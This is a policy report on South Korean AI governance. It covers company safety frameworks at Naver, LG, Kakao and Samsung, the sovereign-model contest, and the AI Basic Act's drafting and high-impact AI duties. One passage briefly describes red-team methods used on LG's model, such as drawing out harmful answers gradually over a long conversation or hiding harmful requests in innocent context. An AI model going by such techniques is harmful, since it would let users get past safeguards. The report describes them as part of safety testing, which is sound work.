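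Naver then assesses each service's expected impact and whether it falls in a "special domain", meaning the areas where the AI Basic Act's high-impact AI is used. A service in the special domain with a high expected impact receives an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards. Services with a lower impact in that domain, or a high impact elsewhere, need safeguards suited to their context. For a service with a narrow use and low impact, Naver sets basic safeguards and deals with further problems after launch.

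For ordinary harms this is an improvement. Naver's shopping agent could cost users money by recommending the wrong product, and the new framework has a clear place for such a loss, which the 2024 one did not. It also covers services that combine Naver's models with other companies' models, which a framework about a single model handles badly. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026) reports that Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, gave this as a reason for the change, saying the company now has to combine several models into services that are safe for tens of millions of people. Naver applied the new process to AI Tab, one of its latest services, from design to launch.

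The new version is weaker on severe risks. It no longer includes loss of control as a category, and it drops the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger and the instruction not to release a system. Naver still decides whether a service meets its safety standards, but it has not published those standards or said what happens if a service fails them. The board still makes the final decision and could presumably stop a launch, though no published rule now requires it to.

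The timing makes the omission odd, because Naver also writes in the new framework that AI agents are beginning to reason and act autonomously within limits set by users. The Seoul commitments allow a signatory to change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Naver has explained why it added services, but not why it dropped loss of control, which it could have kept when it added them.

### LG's published figures

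LG AI Research did not sign the commitments but has published more about its results than either Korean signatory. It issues an annual report that it aligns with the 2020 AI ethics standards and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The latest, *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), lists 226 risks in four groups: 55 on universal human values, 75 on social safety, 60 on Korean sensitivities such as relations with North Korea or the distortion of history, and 36 on future risks, including loss of control over AI. LG wrote five criteria for each risk, and a model's answer fails if it violates any of them.

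LG's staff and outside specialists then act as red teams, attacking the model to find weaknesses. In 2025 they worked in six languages and tried, for example, to draw out a harmful answer gradually over a long conversation or to hide a harmful request in an innocent context. LG added newly discovered types of risk to its list and used the results to train the model further.

LG also built a benchmark with 2,260 test items, at least ten for each risk. Its K-EXAONE model passed 96.1% of them, compared with 92.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 73.0% and 66.2% for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. LG says that foreign models did relatively badly on Korean sensitivities and future risks, which is plausible and a good reason to have a Korean test. But LG wrote the risks, criteria and questions, and trained its model to avoid the same kinds of failure, so the top score is weak evidence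 that K-EXAONE is safer in general.

The exact score is also uncertain. When LG released K-EXAONE, Digital Today reported an average of 97.83 across the benchmark's four categories. The four category scores in the later report average 95.9. LG may have revised the test or the model in between, and an outsider cannot tell which.

LG is more candid about its own projects. In 2025 the laboratory assessed the ethical impact of about 60 AI projects and identified 219 potential risks. Three-fifths concerned data, such as unrepresentative samples or unclear copyright. By the end of the projects, teams had carried out 82% of the planned countermeasures, leaving about 39 undone. LG attributes these mostly to postponed projects and to work it moved into later ones. Its procedure gives every countermeasure a priority, an owner and a deadline, but none of its five stages requires a team to stop if countermeasures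 are unfinished.

### Safety tests for the models of 2025 and 2026

The government can itself ask for safety results through its competition to develop sovereign foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that Korean teams build independently. Five teams entered, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. In January 2026 MSIT eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter because its model did not meet the independence criteria, according to Digital Today. Safety was one of several subjects in a benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, a public body. SK Telecom and LG tied for first on the benchmark with 9.2 out of 10, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

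Safety counted for little in the second round, in August. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) reports that the agency's benchmark was worth 15 of the 100 points and covered seven fields, one of which was safety. If the fields had equal weight, safety was worth about two points. Another 25 points came from an index of nine tests in areas such as coding, science, banking tasks and factual accuracy, none of which measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request. For the agency's benchmark, MSIT published only the best score, SK Telecom's 13.4, and the four teams' average, 13.05. The public therefore has no separate safety score for any of the four models, which include Upstage's Solar Open 2 and Motif Technologies' Motif 3.

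Companies have published some safety information themselves. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how SK Telecom prepared the safety training for its contest entry. The company collected harmful requests in Korean and English, along with harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. It matched each request to one of 50 sets of safety rules and had another model write suitable answers. These answers explain any refusal in plain language and offer a safe alternative where possible.

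KT, a telecoms company outside the contest, published a safety evaluation of its own model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). The evaluation measures how often the model avoids unsafe answers and how often it accepts reasonable requests. The second rate is needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

In August 2026, Kakao published safety results for two small Kanana-2 models. Both came first among models of similar size, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Kakao helped develop the benchmark, AssurAI, with the standards body TTA and the university KAIST. Their involvement makes the test more credible than one a company writes alone, but Kakao still ran it on its own models.

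Several Korean AI releases come with safety evaluations, but the results are hard to compare because LG, KT and Kakao each used different questions. A score of 96% on one test does not indicate how a model would score on another.

### The four companies with safety programmes compared

| | Naver (2026 framework) | LG AI Research | Kakao | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Nine categories; loss of control dropped | 226, including loss of control | Technical and ethical risks | Toxicity, bias, data leaks, dangerous information and others |
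| Thresholds | None published | Pass or fail for single answers, not for a whole model | None published | None published |
| Outside testing | Advice from outside experts | Outside red teams | Outside partners on the benchmark, and an advisory panel | None in the framework |
| Published results | Scores for an earlier model | Benchmark scores, risks found and countermeasures completed | Benchmark scores for Kanana-2 | None in the framework |
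| Power to stop a release | Board decides, with no stated condition | Ethics committee decides, with no stated condition | Top decision-making body reviews, with no stated condition | Developers fix and retest, with no stated condition |

Naver has run a red team since 2021 and in 2024 reported that HyperCLOVA X, its main language model, was safer than rival models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. In April 2024, the company invited the public to attack language models in a challenge covering seven kinds of failure, including human rights violations and cyberattacks.

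Of the four companies, LG is ahead on risks, outside testing and published results. None has a published threshold for a whole model, and all four are weakest in the table's bottom row. Each has people who could probably stop a release, but since Naver's rewrite, no company has told the public what would lead those people to stop one.

### Article 28 and private ethics committees

Article 28 of the AI Basic Act allows companies, universities and research institutes that work on AI to set up a private ethics committee for this kind of internal oversight. The committee can check whether the organisation follows the national ethics principles, look into safety and human rights problems, supervise research and train staff. MSIT can issue model guidelines on how to form and run one.

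A company does not have to create such a committee and faces no fine if it doesn't. If it does create one, it largely decides how the committee works. Article 28 does not require the company to follow the committee's advice, publish it or let the committee block a product. The ethics principles the committee is meant to enforce are also voluntary.

In summer 2026, Kakao added a panel of seven outside experts to its ethics subcommittee (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*). The panel includes specialists in philosophy, ethics education and children's rights, as well as Kim Myung-ju, the director of the state-funded AI Safety Institute. Kakao says it will reflect the panel's recommendations in its policies and make the panel's activities public. The panel gives Kakao better advice than it would get from its own staff. But Kakao appointed the panel, and Kim's institute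 studies the risks of companies' AI, including Kakao's, so his membership should not count as independent approval of Kakao's products.

### Whether companies can regulate themselves

The best argument for self-regulation is that it covers harms the law does not, such as the abusive replies of the chatbot Iruda. LG and Kakao now test their models for much of what Iruda did wrong. They can also react faster than a legislature, as LG did when it added new risks found by its red teams to its list. And a company that publishes a score gives its rivals a reason to publish theirs, although this works better when they all use the same test.

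At a presidential AI council seminar on slowing AI development in October 2026, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that slowing down in Korea alone would lock in the gap with global technology companies. According to 서, he proposed that Korea first acquire AI that can improve itself and then consider slowing down, with safeguards in line with global practice. He has a point about the disadvantage of acting alone. But if self-improving AI is the danger, his order is wrong, because the safeguards would come after the system they are meant to restrain. His argument also doesn't count against publishing thresholds or letting outsiders test a model, which would set a company back much less than a pause.

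Kim Myung-ju, who plans to build a risk management system with LG, Naver and Kakao, said in Asia Business Daily's interview *AI Safety Research Director* that even AI companies do not fully understand the dangers hidden in their systems. If he is right, a company's list of risks will have gaps that its own testers are poorly placed to notice. At the October seminar, Lee Han-ul of the AI security company AIM Intelligence called for the capacity to evaluate and control AI models independently within Korea. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, doubted that the law would catch what companies miss, because its categories of high-impact AI and models above a computing threshold do not fit the unpredictable risks of frontier models.

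The evidence so far favours self-regulation for everyday product safety but counts against it for severe risks. Companies have a commercial reason to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, and their tests for this have become more detailed. They have much less reason to commit to cancelling an expensive model. Naver was the only Korean company to publish such a rule, and it removed the rule two years later without needing anyone's permission.

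## How the AI Basic Act was written, 2020 to 2024

Members of South Korea's parliament proposed AI laws before the government had any AI ethics standards. In November 2019 Kim Kyung-jin, then an independent member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill to promote the AI industry through government plans and support. According to Asia Economy, the NHRCK warned in 2020 that AI could also lead to discrimination, surveillance and other rights violations, and said that a law promoting AI should protect people against them. Kim's bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended that year. Disagreement over how far a law promoting the industry should also restrain it lasted until the December 2024 vote.

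### The merged bill of February 2023

The next Assembly sat from May 2020 to May 2024, and its first AI bill dates from July 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Not the End but the Beginning*. Park counts eleven AI bills in that term. MSIT did much of the preparatory work for these bills. It told the National Information Society Agency to draft a law, and between 2020 and 2023 it set up four successive task forces of lawyers, academics and other specialists. Korean ministries can submit bills themselves, but they often leave this to members of parliament, whose bills need no advance public notice or regulatory impact assessment.

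On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee approved a single bill that merged the earlier proposals. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), campaigners who opposed the bill, write in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* that the minutes contain little debate on the main issues. They also objected that parliament had held too few public hearings on a completely new law.

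### "Allow first, regulate later"

The merged bill included a clause on the principle of "allow first, regulate later", which the government had adopted in its National AI Strategy of 2019. Under this principle, companies may develop and sell new AI products without waiting for rules, and the state regulates once problems appear. The clause stated the principle without setting up a procedure. It would probably have mattered most in later disputes, where a company could have cited it against a strict reading of another law.

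Supporters of light regulation argued that the EU was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that Korea, with AI developers such as Naver and Kakao, had no reason to hurry. Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, described and rejected this argument in an article for APC. He wanted a law to address AI's risks, but the merged bill let companies go ahead, with no penalties for them and no remedies for people they harmed.

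In May 2021, 120 civic groups called for a national supervisory system, transparency and public participation, risk assessment, and a way for victims to get redress. In March 2023, civic groups asked the science and ICT committee to re-examine the merged bill from the beginning. MSIT replied in writing in April, and the groups sent a rebuttal.

The NHRCK agreed with them on the main point. In August 2023 it recommended that the Speaker of the National Assembly remove the clause and add provisions against discrimination and human rights violations, including human rights impact assessments. With the bill stalled, MSIT pressed for a vote before the AI Seoul Summit. The minister, Lee Jong-ho, warned in early May 2024 that the opportunity would be lost if parliament did not act that month, but the parliamentary term ended without a vote.

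Accounts differ on when the clause was dropped. Park says it was removed during the new Assembly's review, while Chang and colleagues report that MSIT had given it up before the previous Assembly's term ended. Both are partly right. The ruling People Power Party's main bill in the new Assembly omitted the clause, as MSIT had promised, but bills by Kim Sung-won and Kim Woo-young brought it back. The committee then left it out of the final text.

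MSIT gave up little by dropping the clause, because removing a statement of principle added no duty for anyone. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had incorporated civil society's objections only minimally. The NHRCK's other request, for impact assessments, was included in the final Act, but only as something companies should "endeavor" to do. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights (Part 1)* goes further and argues that the process did not reflect the NHRCK's views at all. That is too harsh as a description of the text, since parliament weakened the request for impact assessments but adopted the NHRCK's less demanding proposal in full.

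### What companies wanted

Companies were less united than the civic groups. Naver and Kakao welcomed the support for industry but worried about the regulation. Park considers their strength one reason Korea could depart from the EU model. Naver had about 63% of the Korean search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%, so strict rules would have affected domestic companies as well as American ones.

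The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other US companies, commented on an early bill in August 2021. It asked for clearer definitions of users, operators and high-risk AI, and asked that duties to explain AI decisions depend on the risk and context. It also wanted private ethics committees to stay independent and warned against turning ethical principles into legal rules.

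Industry representatives continued to criticise the Act after it passed. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, they objected to the rules on high-impact AI and watermarks and to the ministry's power to investigate, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Their main demand was a grace period of two to three years.

### How 19 bills became one

Members of the new Assembly filed AI bills as soon as it opened in mid-2024. On 31 October, four civic groups, among them Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, published a joint opinion on the 11 bills then pending. Most of the bills resembled each other, and a few had provisions that the others lacked:

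- Kwon Chil-seung's bill was the only one to ban any uses of AI.
- Hwang Hee's AI liability bill was the only one to give users rights, such as an explanation and a chance to object. It also proposed a committee to mediate disputes.
- Lee Hoon-ki's bill included an impact assessment, which companies only had to make an effort to carry out.
- Jo In-cheol's bill included an emergency stop for AI products.
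- Kim Woo-young's bill clearly separated companies that provide AI from organisations that operate it in their own work.

The groups supported Kim's distinction because the other bills left it unclear whether a hospital that uses diagnostic AI is an operator or a user. They warned that nobody could then tell who had duties and who had rights. Parliament did not adopt his definitions, and the same uncertainty now affects hospitals and hiring firms under the Act.

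MSIT argued for minimal regulation because Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI. The groups answered with two cases from late 2023. Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot had crushed a worker to death after mistaking him for a box. The death is the stronger evidence for the groups' position because it shows that automated systems were already causing serious physical harm. The dismissals were a problem of employment policy, and none of the duties the groups proposed for high-risk AI would have prevented them.

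The science and ICT committee held a hearing in September and merged 19 bills on 26 November, after two subcommittee meetings. (Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts 20 bills.) The committee replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. The merged text had more protections than the ruling party's bill. It defined affected persons, added the assessment of school pupils to the high-impact areas, and gave MSIT the power to investigate companies and order them to correct breaches.

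The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks bills before the final vote, discussed the bill on 17 December. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the investigation power because it was not in the original bills. An official from the culture ministry asked that the bill require disclosure of lists of the data used to train generative AI. According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Kim Hyun of the opposition Democratic Party called this unacceptable, and the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said the government had settled the matter that morning and the official had bypassed her superiors. The committee's chairman wanted to pass the bill first and fix any gaps later by amendment.

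The full National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and 12 days after it impeached him. The parties agreed on little else that month, but both overwhelmingly supported the bill, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

### Why Korea followed the EU model

The EU had a practical reason to write one law for all AI, since 27 countries share its market. Park asks why Korea, which had no such reason, still chose the EU's model over the sector-by-sector rules of Britain, Japan or the US federal government.

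Park's explanation begins with MSIT, which was formed by merging a science ministry and a telecoms ministry. AI policy went to the telecoms side, which had started as a postal agency and gradually extended its authority to telephone companies, internet services and digital platforms. Several ministries were competing to regulate AI, and a general law would give MSIT authority over it in every industry. Park calls this bureaucratic rent-seeking, meaning that officials pursue power for their own institution at public expense.

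Park also says that MSIT put speed ahead of quality. The Korean public tends to blame the government when an accident happens and no law punishes those responsible, which made waiting risky for officials. To get a law quickly, MSIT needed the civic groups and the progressive members of parliament who wanted EU-style protection. It put industrial support and regulation into one bill so each side had a reason to accept the other's part. He reports that officials informally implied that support for industry was the main aim and that regulation was a concession needed to pass the law.

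Park thinks parliament did little to correct the result. Disputes over public broadcasting dominate the science and ICT committee, where 11 of the 20 members were former journalists and three had a background in science or IT. He attributes some of the drafting errors, including overlapping rules on AI-generated content, to this lack of expertise.

Park had a stake in the dispute. He advised MSIT against the EU model in 2021 and argued for rules tailored to particular uses of AI in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023). He later chaired the group whose draft became the prototype for the presidential council's instruction to amend the Act. He discloses that MSIT funded the grants behind his study, but that gives him, if anything, a reason to criticize the ministry less. His long support for a rival model is a better reason to treat his account with caution. He can document MSIT's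 history and its ministers' calls for haste. It is harder to establish that the ministry's motive was to gain power, because that claim rests on his reading of the history and on unattributed remarks.

The government argued instead that Korea needed a basic law to make its AI industry competitive and to give people reason to trust the technology, and said it had taken domestic conditions into account. MSIT has since described its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. The civic groups doubted that industry needed the law at all. They pointed out that a statute on digital technology already allowed the government to promote AI, and that MSIT had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025.

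Park thinks the ministry wanted to regulate too much, while the campaigners think it resisted regulation for the sake of industry. Both views could fit a ministry that mainly wanted authority over AI, since it could accept a law like the Act, with a very wide scope and weak duties. But an honest attempt at compromise would also have produced the same law, so its text cannot prove either account of the ministry's motives.

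### What the Act contains

The Act had 43 articles in six chapters when parliament passed it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists them as follows, leaving aside later additions:

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, principles and scope |
| II. Governance | 6–12 | Three-year national plan, presidential council, policy centre and AI Safety Institute |
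| III. Technology and industry | 13–26 | Research, training data, start-ups, skilled workers, industrial clusters and data centres |
| IV. Ethics and trust | 27–36 | Voluntary principles and certification (27–30), duties of companies (31–36) |
| V. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding, statistics and investigations |
| VI. Penalties | 42–43 | Criminal penalties and administrative fines |

Park's categories do not match the Act's chapters. He classes 16 articles as promotion, 12 as regulation and 10 as institutional. The remaining five are general provisions. Even the 12 regulatory articles include the voluntary ethics principles and committees. By January 2026, parliament had added three more articles, all of them promotion measures in Chapter III.

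The number of articles is only a rough measure of balance. Much of Chapter III lists what the government may support without imposing duties on companies, while a single article in Chapter IV can require a company to change how it runs a product. Still, 양 also concludes that the Act combines the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, and leans towards industry.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, calls Korea the first country to combine a national strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one AI statute. ITIF supports most of the industrial policy but criticizes the regulation. In the Korean edition, it argues that computing thresholds, labels and high-impact designations give companies more paperwork without making them more accountable. The civic groups also expected the duties to achieve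 little, but they wanted more specific duties with penalties, whereas ITIF wants parliament to restructure the law.

### No banned uses

The Act does not ban any use of AI. The four civic groups wanted a list of banned uses like the EU's, which covers practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and building facial recognition databases from photos on the internet. They argued that if parliament left such systems legal, companies would invest in them and then resist a later ban. They welcomed Kwon's attempt to ban some uses but criticised his bill for leaving the list to a government decree while putting broad exceptions in the statute itself.

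The government replied that only the EU had such bans and that bans could hold back industry. The first point was a reason for caution in 2024, but it left open whether the practices were acceptable. The second carries some weight against vague bans, since a company might abandon a lawful product to be safe, but much less against a short, precise list. The groups were right about timing, because a ban costs companies least before they have built anything.

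Governments also use some of the practices on such a list. Oh describes a project to upgrade airport immigration checks in which the justice ministry and MSIT gave a private company facial recognition data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners without their consent. The project weakens the argument that bans are mainly a burden on industry. It also supports the groups' demand for an independent regulator, since every bill they examined put MSIT in charge.

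### The defence and national security exemption

Article 4 excludes AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, so a system that also has civilian uses should remain under the Act. A presidential decree determines which systems qualify for the exemption. Chang and colleagues report that the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency, asked for the exemption.

At the committee meeting on 17 December, two weeks after martial law, the Democratic Party's Kim Yong-min said leaving the definition to a decree amounted to excluding everything. He asked whether the exemption could cover tracking the locations of members of parliament, which he said had happened during the recent "insurrection". He wanted the Act to treat defence AI as high-impact. Yoo answered that the basic law should go ahead and that parliament could pass a separate law on defence if necessary.

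There is a reasonable case for a separate law. MSIT's inspectors can demand documents and visit premises, which is hard to reconcile with military secrecy, and the Act's duties suit commercial suppliers better than an army. The EU's law also excludes military and national security systems. But Yoo's answer left these systems uncovered until a separate law passed, and nothing obliged parliament to pass one. Chang and colleagues proposed a better approach, in which the Act would cover these systems until a special law replaced it.

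### Complaints and compensation

People harmed by AI can report a suspected breach to MSIT, which may then investigate. This partly meets the civic groups' request for a right to complain. However, the Act gives those people no right to challenge the AI's decision or claim compensation. Article 3 includes the principle that affected people should receive an explanation as far as is technically and reasonably possible, but the Act provides no procedure for demanding one.

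Hwang's bill would have gone further. Users of high-risk AI could have demanded an explanation, objected to the system or refused it, and asked for relevant records. If the company withheld the records, they could have applied for an order to release them. The civic groups supported these rights but noted that they might not cover someone whose welfare claim an AI system assesses, because that person may not count as its "user". AI liability was not a new subject for parliament, since Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) reproduces an earlier bill on it from February 2023.

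The argument for leaving such rights out is that a framework law should set general rules and let other statutes deal with particular problems, and Yoo defended the Act this way. Korean law does offer some protection elsewhere. The Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or ask for an explanation, and the plaintiffs in the Iruda case won compensation over their personal data.

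But that protection is narrow. The right to refuse applies only to fully automated decisions, so an employer could avoid it by having a manager see the AI's score and make the final choice. A person injured by a machine may have no data protection claim and would have to prove fault under ordinary liability law, probably without access to the company's records. Hwang's proposal on records would have helped with this problem, and parliament could have adopted it without creating a new compensation system.

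## High-impact AI: which systems count and what their operators must do

Most of the AI Basic Act's preventive duties apply only to high-impact AI, which Article 2(4) defines by two conditions. The system must operate in an area that the Act lists, and it must have the potential to significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Software that orders bandages for a hospital meets the first condition but probably not the second. An app that automatically invests people's savings could ruin someone, but it is unclear whether it falls within any listed area.

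### The listed areas

CSET's translation of the Act lists ten areas and one open category. MSIT's guideline on determining high-impact AI narrows most of the ten. The right-hand column follows Park's summary of the 22 January 2026 version.

| Area in the Act | What the guideline treats as high-impact |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
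| Health care systems | Services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | Devices at level 4, the highest risk level |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loans | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
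| Transport | Self-driving cars at level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain traffic facilities |
| Public bodies' decisions on matters such as eligibility and charges | Certain fully automated decisions |
| Assessment of pupils up to secondary school | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary education |

The open category covers any other area the government adds by decree, which needs no vote in parliament. MSIT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists only the original ten areas.

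The area that includes hiring and loans is the hardest to delimit because the Act gives only those two examples. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a Seoul seminar on 16 November 2026 that companies cannot tell whether it also covers setting insurance premiums, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring. 김 reported that Kang asked for a definition that lets companies predict whether a system is high-impact, not for all of these uses to be included. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that may fall outside the Act but could still harm consumers.

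One of the amendment bills of summer 2026, proposed by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other members, would settle the personnel question. It would add AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation or personnel management to the high-impact class, according to 안. The bill covers employees and other people who provide labour. It fills a gap, because a hiring tool can currently be high-impact while a tool that later sets the same person's shifts may not be, even though it could affect the worker every day for years. Another bill, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would leave this class unchanged and let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety.

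### How the ministry judges a significant effect

MSIT addressed the criteria for the second condition in the draft Enforcement Decree of November 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* (2025) reported, and set out the method in more detail in the determination guideline. Under the draft guideline, as Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) explains, a company looks at the system's purpose, functions and context of use, and then weighs how essential the right or interest at stake is and how much the risk to it increases. The company may use measurements and indicators but should not rely on them entirely.

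It should also consider the system's positive effects and whether society accepts it. The positive effects are an odd factor to include here, because they are a good reason to allow a system but don't reduce its risks. An operator could use them to argue that a useful but dangerous system needs no risk management plan.

A system often falls outside the high-impact class when a human makes the final decision. For hiring and public services, the guideline covers only fully automated systems, so a firm whose managers make the final hiring choice would seem to be outside it. Park concludes that the guideline largely excludes uses without full autonomy. However, a loan review can qualify if AI significantly affects it, even when a loan officer signs off.

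One reason to give weight to the human is that a person who understands the case can catch an error before it does damage. Another is that MSIT wanted to avoid regulating activities that other laws already cover. But the rule works only if the person actually makes the decision. A recruiter with 500 applications and a ranked list may never look below the top 20, and the firm could still describe the process as human. Kang Ji-won made a related point about staff who consult a score when assessing job or loan applicants. Someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, and the criteria for that are still unclear.

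In January 2026 MSIT said that few uses of AI currently count as high-impact apart from self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which need no driver within set conditions. It said the rules on high-impact AI are aimed at future risks. The statement is hard to reconcile with the guideline's entries for exams and loan reviews, neither of which requires full automation. A company that reads only the ministry's statement will probably conclude that it has nothing to do, though the guideline might lead it to a different conclusion.

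MSIT's support desk for the Act had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, of which 117, about a quarter, concerned whether a system was high-impact, according to 조's report in the Electronic Times, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Only the transparency duties prompted more, with 212. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people can disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect, and that the test should be in a statute or a binding decree. The history of MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI supports her view. MSIT issued it on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026). Quick corrections are useful, but companies need a more stable basis for deciding whether they have legal duties.

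### From self-review to confirmation

Article 33 first requires an AI business operator to review whether AI is high-impact before providing it or a product or service that uses it. According to Park, MSIT's guidelines assign this review to the developer. The developer works through the two conditions using the determination guideline.

An operator that is unsure whether its system is high-impact may ask MSIT to confirm it. Under the duties guideline, an operator that already considers its system high-impact can start carrying out the duties without asking. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds need a representative in Korea, who handles these requests for them.

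MSIT must then answer. It can set up a specialised committee for advice, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a formal procedure that can draw on such experts. Article 33 leaves the procedure to the Decree and itself sets no deadline for the ministry and no rule on whether the company may launch its product while it waits.

The weak point is the first step, in which a company reviews its own system. Article 33 does not require the company to publish or file a conclusion that the system is not high-impact, so outsiders may never learn that a review took place. Asking MSIT for confirmation gives a company in doubt certainty, but it may also bring five duties that the company could have avoided by deciding the question in its own favour. This arrangement depends on MSIT checking some of these decisions later, which it seldom does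 during the grace period.

### The five duties in Article 34

An operator that provides high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. It must also ensure human oversight and keep records of all these measures. The presidential council can add to these duties. The Act describes each duty only briefly, and most of the practical detail comes from the duties guideline, which the standards body TTA prepared with MSIT. The guideline draws on TTA's own development guide, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

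Risk management starts with a plan that covers the system from development to withdrawal. The operator identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and serious it is, deals with it, and revises its policy based on experience. It must also make people responsible for this work. A small company can use existing staff, although the guideline, which is not binding, recommends that they be independent of the development team. For larger operators, the guideline also calls for an independent internal assessment or outside certification.

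How an operator finds and fixes faults depends on whether it built the model. A company that built its own can inspect the model's weights and retrain it to remove a fault. A company that uses an open-source model has to start with the weaknesses others have reported, test the system by attacking it, and add filters or further training. It should also plan how to switch quickly to another model.

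Operators must explain the AI's final result and the main criteria behind it, and give an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. Under MSIT's division of labour, the developer prepares the technical grounds and the data overview, and the deployer writes and carries out the explanation plan. They do not have to explain every calculation. A result that seriously affects a user's rights needs a detailed explanation, but a general account of the system is enough for minor outputs. The distinction is sensible, though the "technically feasible" limit gives the most opaque systems the lightest duty. Park adds that different systems need different kinds of explanation. A job applicant needs to know the criteria, while someone living near a nuclear plant has more use for safety standards, test procedures and incident logs.

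To protect users, the operator checks the quality of its training data, handles that data lawfully and tests the system before release. Afterwards it monitors the system, responds to problems and collects feedback. A deployer should also have a procedure for users who object to a decision or want it explained. The deployer could have a human expert re-examine the case, or use the system's logs to show how the AI reached its result. This procedure is close to the right of objection that parliament left out of the Act, but it is only advice on how to write a protection plan, and it covers only users.

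The operator decides, according to the risk, whether human oversight involves constant or occasional intervention. Someone needs the authority to step in immediately and clear criteria for doing so. The guideline's methods include error detection and a stop switch. Park would set different requirements for two situations that the Act treats alike. When AI judges people, a human at the organisation making the decision would approve each result, and when AI runs physical equipment, the developer would monitor it and be able to act in an emergency.

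Finally, Article 27 of the Decree requires operators to document what they did and keep the evidence for five years. They must also display, at their premises or online, the main contents of their risk management and explanation plans, their user protection plan, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI. They may leave out trade secrets. This duty is binding because it is in the Decree. It may also be the most useful one for outsiders, because a journalist or a rejected applicant can look for this information and report if it is missing.

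### When other laws or another company's work is enough

Article 34 lets operators count equivalent measures taken under other laws toward their duties, so they don't have to repeat the work. The Decree lists the cases where this applies. According to Park, an operator can skip some or all of the duties for nuclear plants, digital medical products and autonomous cars or ships if it complies with the law for that sector. His list mostly covers safety risks that experienced regulators oversee, and it does not include hiring or lending.

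Other laws impose similar duties but do not replace these. For instance, the Personal Information Protection Act requires organisations to secure personal data and appoint a privacy officer. The duties guideline compares that officer with the people who manage AI risks, but notes that the privacy law deals only with personal data. A hiring tool could keep applicants' files secure and still unfairly reject older people.

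Deployers get separate relief for duties the developer has already carried out. If the developer has met the risk management, explanation and user protection duties, in full or in part, the deployer counts as having done the same, unless the deployer has changed the system's function in a major way, for example by giving it a very different purpose. The relief does not cover the duties on human oversight or records. A deployer can ask the developer for the documents it needs, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate.

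Under the duties guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system has made a major change and becomes a developer itself. Park therefore goes too far in writing that neither the Act nor the guidelines reassign responsibility when a system changes. But Park is right that there is still no clear statement that the original model's developer is no longer responsible.

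### The impact assessment in Article 35

An impact assessment examines in advance how a product or service that uses high-impact AI could affect people's fundamental rights. An operator "shall implement" the measures in Article 34 but need only "endeavor" to make an assessment, so MSIT cannot enforce the assessment requirement.

The incentive to have a product assessed comes from public purchasing, because state bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have undergone an assessment. This could influence a vendor that sells to city governments, but it gives a private bank almost no reason to act because its customers are not state bodies.

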